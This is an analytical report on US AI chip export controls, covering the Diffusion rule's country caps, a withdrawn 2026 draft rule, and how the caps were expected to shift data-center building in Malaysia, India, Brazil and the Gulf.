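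Both thresholds were much higher than those in the Diffusion rule. A thousand GB300s have a TPP of 60 million, more than twice the small-order limit, though even these purchases would have needed a license. The total for 200,000 GB300s is 12 billion TPP, about 15 times the country cap and more than twice the highest limit for a company with national status. Most Tier 2 governments could have avoided negotiations under the draft, because few companies would build clusters that large. But close allies such as Germany and Japan would have lost the general exemption they had under the Diffusion rule.

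The investment condition was new. It resembled the terms of recent licenses for the United Arab Emirates, which required one dollar of investment in American AI infrastructure for every dollar spent on AI data centers there. Similar terms would have required buyers in other countries to raise far more capital. Tom's Hardware calculated that such terms would double the price of chips, but that is an overstatement, because an investor in an American data center owns an asset that can earn money. It is unclear whether the draft required both investment and security assurances. Freifeld (2026), reporting for Reuters, described them as alternatives.

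The Commerce Department denied that it was returning to the Diffusion rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". It said officials were discussing how to formalize the approach behind its Middle East agreements. The White House had been reviewing the draft, called the "AI Action Plan Implementation" rule, since February 26, and the administration withdrew it on March 13. Freifeld reported that a US official told Reuters it "was always a draft". A former official thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration.

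The regulation that BIS issued in November 2026, which Morrison Foerster summarize, did not adopt the draft's worldwide license requirement.

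## What analysts expected the caps to do to data-center building

Analysts expected the caps to redirect data-center building more than to reduce it. Malaysia had the most to lose, because developers there were preparing far more space for AI chips than the chips allowed under the country cap could fill. American cloud companies and Tier 1 countries such as Australia stood to gain much of the business. It was less clear whether data centers already under way in Tier 2 would find new tenants or stand empty.

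### The cap in dollars and megawatts

Harithas estimated that 50,000 H100s would cost roughly $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast about the new rule, Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, used a price of about $30,000 each, which would bring the total to $1.5 billion. Patel and colleagues estimated that filling the cap with GB300s would have cost about $1 billion. Oracle alone planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, more than any of these totals.

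The cap was generous for scientific computing. Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant, said on the podcast that the fastest supercomputer in the United States, which models nuclear weapons at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has 44,000 GPUs. The cap would have allowed any Tier 2 country to build one that large.

Developers size data centers by the power available to the computers, in megawatts (MW). Nvidia rates its standard H100 server, which holds eight chips, at up to 10.2 kilowatts. A full country cap of H100s would fill about 6,240 of these servers and draw about 64 MW. Nvidia sells GB300s, part of its Blackwell generation, in racks of 72, and Harithas gives a maximum of 130 kilowatts per Blackwell rack. A full country cap of GB300s would fill about 183 racks and draw about 24 MW. Cooling would add to both figures.

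The cap limits total computing power, and newer chips provide more of it per kilowatt. By these ratings, a GB300 rack has about 2.7 times as much TPP per kilowatt as an H100 server, or 1.8 times if the GB300 is rated at its 8-bit speed. With better chips, a country would therefore have reached the same cap with fewer megawatts of data centers. This would have mattered much more to landlords who charge by the megawatt than to researchers who need computing.

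| Limit under the rule | TPP, millions | Power if filled with H100s | Power if filled with GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception, per buyer and year | 26.9 | 2 MW | 0.8 MW |
| Country cap, 2025 through 2027 | 790 | 64 MW | 24 MW |
| Country cap doubled through government assurances | 1,580 | 127 MW | 48 MW |
| National validated status, per company in 2027 | 5,064 | 408 MW | 152 MW |

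### Where developers planned to build

The most detailed estimates came from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which tracks data centers site by site. In January 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that purchases of AI chips would account for more than 5 gigawatts (GW) of data-center capacity in Tier 2 by 2027. That is enough to power the chips allowed under about 210 country caps if they were all GB300s, or 79 if they were all H100s. They cautioned that the rule did not directly threaten all of this capacity, because some of the demand came from American cloud companies, which could get universal validated status. They added that government-backed national AI projects were too small to matter much globally.

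Patel and colleagues counted about 3 GW of data-center capacity under construction in Malaysia over a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. They argued that only AI could explain so much capacity in one place. Harithas, using the same firm's data, wrote that nearly half of Malaysia's 2027 capacity was suited to Nvidia's most advanced chips. That portion, about 1.7 GW, is the safer basis for a calculation, and it would still be enough to run about 71 country caps' worth of GB300s.

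Harithas compared the plans of several Tier 2 countries in early 2025:

| Country | Planned data-center capacity | Main builders and tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | About 3.5 GW by 2027, up from 100 MW in 2023 | ByteDance, Oracle, and the Malaysian conglomerate YTL with Nvidia |
| India | About 3 GW, and a proposed 3 GW campus in Jamnagar | US cloud companies; Reliance Industries in Jamnagar |
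| Indonesia | One campus that could grow to 500 MW | BDx; Tencent had pledged $500 million for another site |
| Brazil | A São Paulo campus of more than 350 MW, and a proposed 4.75 GW "AI City" | Scala Data Centers |
| United Arab Emirates | 406 MW across 13 campuses | G42 and its affiliate Khazna |

Harithas expected the caps to hurt India more than any country except Malaysia, although India's dependence on US cloud companies gave it some protection. Reliance's planned campus was more exposed because Reliance is an Indian company. Even with national validated status, it could have filled only about 5% of a 3 GW campus with GB300s by 2027. But Reliance had only just announced the project, and few developers could finish a campus that size in three years.

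Brazil's AI City, which would cost more than $90 billion, was still a proposal. The site was attractive because it had an existing 3 GW substation and unused wind and hydroelectric power nearby. Patel and colleagues were unsure how the rule would affect such projects, though they expected American companies to become somewhat less willing to build very large sites overseas. The Gulf states had small confirmed plans through 2027 and much larger ones for later, including about 5 GW for G42 and Khazna across the Middle East. Construction had not started on most of those projects.

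Harithas expected some of the displaced projects to move to Tier 1, especially Australia, which had about 3 GW of planned capacity, plentiful energy and experienced data-center landlords. These findings rely heavily on SemiAnalysis's proprietary model, so the similar findings of Patel and colleagues do not independently confirm them.

### Whether data centers would have stood empty

Harithas warned that some of the new data centers could become "stranded assets", buildings that cost billions and earn too little to repay their loans. Harithas argued that developers had planned more capacity than they could fill under the cap and had designed it for controlled chips. The argument was also that many of the companies that would use it had no validated status, and that approval might come too late for the lenders.

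The numbers for Malaysia support the first step. Even a doubled cap, filled entirely with GB300s, would have used less than 3% of the 1.7 GW meant for advanced AI chips. However, the cap applied only to companies without validated status, so the remaining capacity would have needed approved tenants but would not necessarily have stood empty.

Owners could also have installed chips that the rule did not control. Goodrich expected developing countries that wanted to avoid licensing to buy Nvidia's H20. Harithas had argued that older or weaker chips would waste the buildings' expensive cooling and power systems. An owner who had paid for 130-kilowatt racks would have earned a poor return with such chips, but still more than by leaving the hall empty.

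Many of Malaysia's expected tenants were Chinese. Harithas reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, would lease 628 MW there by 2027, some of it from the data-center company DayOne. ByteDance could not have gained validated status, but it could have rented computing power from a company with that status, as long as it did not train the largest models without permission. Goodrich said on the podcast that nobody outside the supply chain knew how much of Southeast Asia's chip demand was local.

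American cloud companies were the obvious replacement tenants, but the rule would have limited each to placing 7% of its computing power in any one Tier 2 country. Patel and colleagues found that Microsoft's planned investments in Malaysia already put it near the limit, so it could have added little there. Oracle's plans put it far over. If its planned $6.5 billion had all gone to equipment that counted toward the limit, Oracle would have needed about $93 billion of comparable equipment worldwide to stay within 7%. Some of the money would have gone to buildings and ordinary servers, which did not count. Oracle could instead have applied for national status in Malaysia, which required BIS approval.

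Under the same limit, it is hard to see how American companies could have filled the whole 1.7 GW. Filling it with GB300s would take about 3.6 million H100-equivalents. For that to be 7% of their computing power, the companies would have needed a combined total of about 51 million H100-equivalents. Harithas cites a SemiAnalysis projection that US cloud companies and AI labs would have 14.3 million AI chips of all types in the United States by the end of 2025. The companies might have reached 51 million H100-equivalents by 2027 if they kept growing quickly, but each would also have had to put its maximum share in Malaysia.

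National status would have helped more, since eleven companies at the 2027 limit could have filled nearly all of the 1.7 GW with GB300s. Goodrich thought well-funded companies such as G42 would manage the application, while a small cloud company in Nepal might not. He also doubted that some of the smaller projects made sense.

Harithas's point about lenders depends on how long approval would have taken. Developers borrow heavily to build data centers and count on tenants moving in quickly. An applicant for national status needed the approval of four US government departments, and a Malaysian company would first have had to wait for an arrangement between the US and Malaysian governments, so loan payments could have begun before any chips arrived. This is plausible, but Harithas argues from how developers usually finance data centers and gives no example of a loan in trouble.

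Harithas expected many owners to avoid the problem by leasing to Tier 1 cloud companies, which could install chips immediately once they had universal status. Malaysia would have lost some independence and probably some rent, since a landlord with loans to repay and few eligible tenants has little bargaining power. The 7% limit would likely have delayed or prevented some of the planned capacity. Most of it would have been stranded only if few companies had gained national status.

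### Easier access for the Gulf

The rule would have loosened an existing license requirement for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Heim gave the example of Microsoft, which could have replaced a series of licenses for the Emirates with one universal approval. Patel and colleagues called the new regime "far more permissive" for these countries, and Harithas thought the Emirates was well placed to get national status for its companies.

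Goujon and colleagues, however, thought the Tier 2 conditions were apparently aimed at the Emirates and Saudi Arabia in particular. The two views are compatible, because the rule made it easier to start building and harder to build at the largest scale. The 406 MW that G42 and Khazna planned through 2027 would hold about 318,000 H100s, almost exactly the national limit for that year. Filled with GB300s, the same buildings would hold 2.7 times the limit. This assumes one company owned all the chips and used every megawatt for AI, so it probably overstates the problem.

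### Total chip sales

Patel and colleagues thought the rule might not meaningfully reduce total shipments of AI chips. Companies could build more in Tier 1, where most capacity already was, and American cloud companies could take over some of the overseas projects. According to Goujon and colleagues, defenders of the rule argued that its geographic limits would have little immediate effect because well over half of the world's AI computing power was in the United States.

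On the ChinaTalk podcast, Dylan Patel was less optimistic, saying that "you can't reshore everything" because Western countries were short of data centers, and that many of the chips would have had no data center to house them. He also thought Nvidia would lose sales because Chinese demand had been supporting the market.

Electricity statistics partly support the more optimistic view. Goujon and colleagues calculated that, over the previous five years, the United States had on average added enough generating capacity to produce 90 terawatt-hours a year more than growing demand required. The 5 GW of AI capacity that SemiAnalysis expected in Tier 2 would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year if it ran constantly, not counting cooling. But national totals do not show whether a particular site can get a grid connection or transformers in time. Patel and colleagues wrote that shortages of electrical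 equipment were holding back growth in the United States and sending developers abroad.

### What buyers ordered without the caps

Developers kept building in Tier 2 without the caps. In March 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia for AI research. The hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion, according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reports that Aolani Cloud would own and run the cluster, and that Nvidia considered the arrangement legal. The Decoder reported that ByteDance was also discussing more capacity in Indonesia.

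At 36,000 TPP per chip, the order comes to 1,296 million TPP, or about 1.6 country caps. Tom's Hardware identifies the systems as 500 GB200 racks. Their chips are rated slightly higher, at about 40,000 TPP, which would bring the order to 1.8 caps. The racks would draw about 65 MW. The project was still a plan, and Aolani told the *Journal* that it was operating with about $100 million in hardware, a small fraction of what the project required.

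Enforcing the rule would not necessarily have stopped the deal. The order exceeded the country cap but was within the 1,899 million TPP that a company with national status would have been allowed in early 2026. Aolani might have gained that status, or ByteDance might have rented from an American company instead.

In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved even larger purchases in the Gulf, authorizing G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. That is 2,100 million TPP per company, about 2.7 times the country cap and more than the 1,582.5 million TPP that a company with national status could have owned at the end of 2025. But that limit would have risen above 2,100 million within months, and BIS could have changed it. The approvals show how much the Gulf companies wanted to buy and what the Trump administration would accept,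 but not what the Biden administration's rule would have allowed after negotiations.

Malaysia's boom has continued. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment in the sector at nearly $100 billion since 2021. The country's trade minister gives a total of 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW, according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). That is nearly seven times the capacity Harithas expected by 2027, but the figures are not comparable because maximum demand is a ceiling on what the sites may draw. A former project manager also told Mustaffa that operators sign electricity contracts well before they have customers. DayOne, for example, began exploring up to 1.5 GW of on-site generation for one planned development in August 2026, according to Telecompaper's *DayOne and TNB explore 1.5 GW on-site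 power supply*.

Chinese companies have remained important customers. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data center in Johor, Malaysia. The United States put Speedmatrix on its trade blacklist in November 2026.

The license requirements that BIS introduced that month offer some evidence about lenders. Data centers that already supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license to continue, according to Morrison Foerster. Samuel Tan, who heads a property consultancy, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective and that projects dependent on Chinese customers could have trouble getting funding. The former project manager thought up to half of the capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". These are early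 opinions, and the regulation has no country cap and exempts American companies from the new license requirement for Malaysia. They still support Harithas's view that export controls can frighten lenders before a building is finished.
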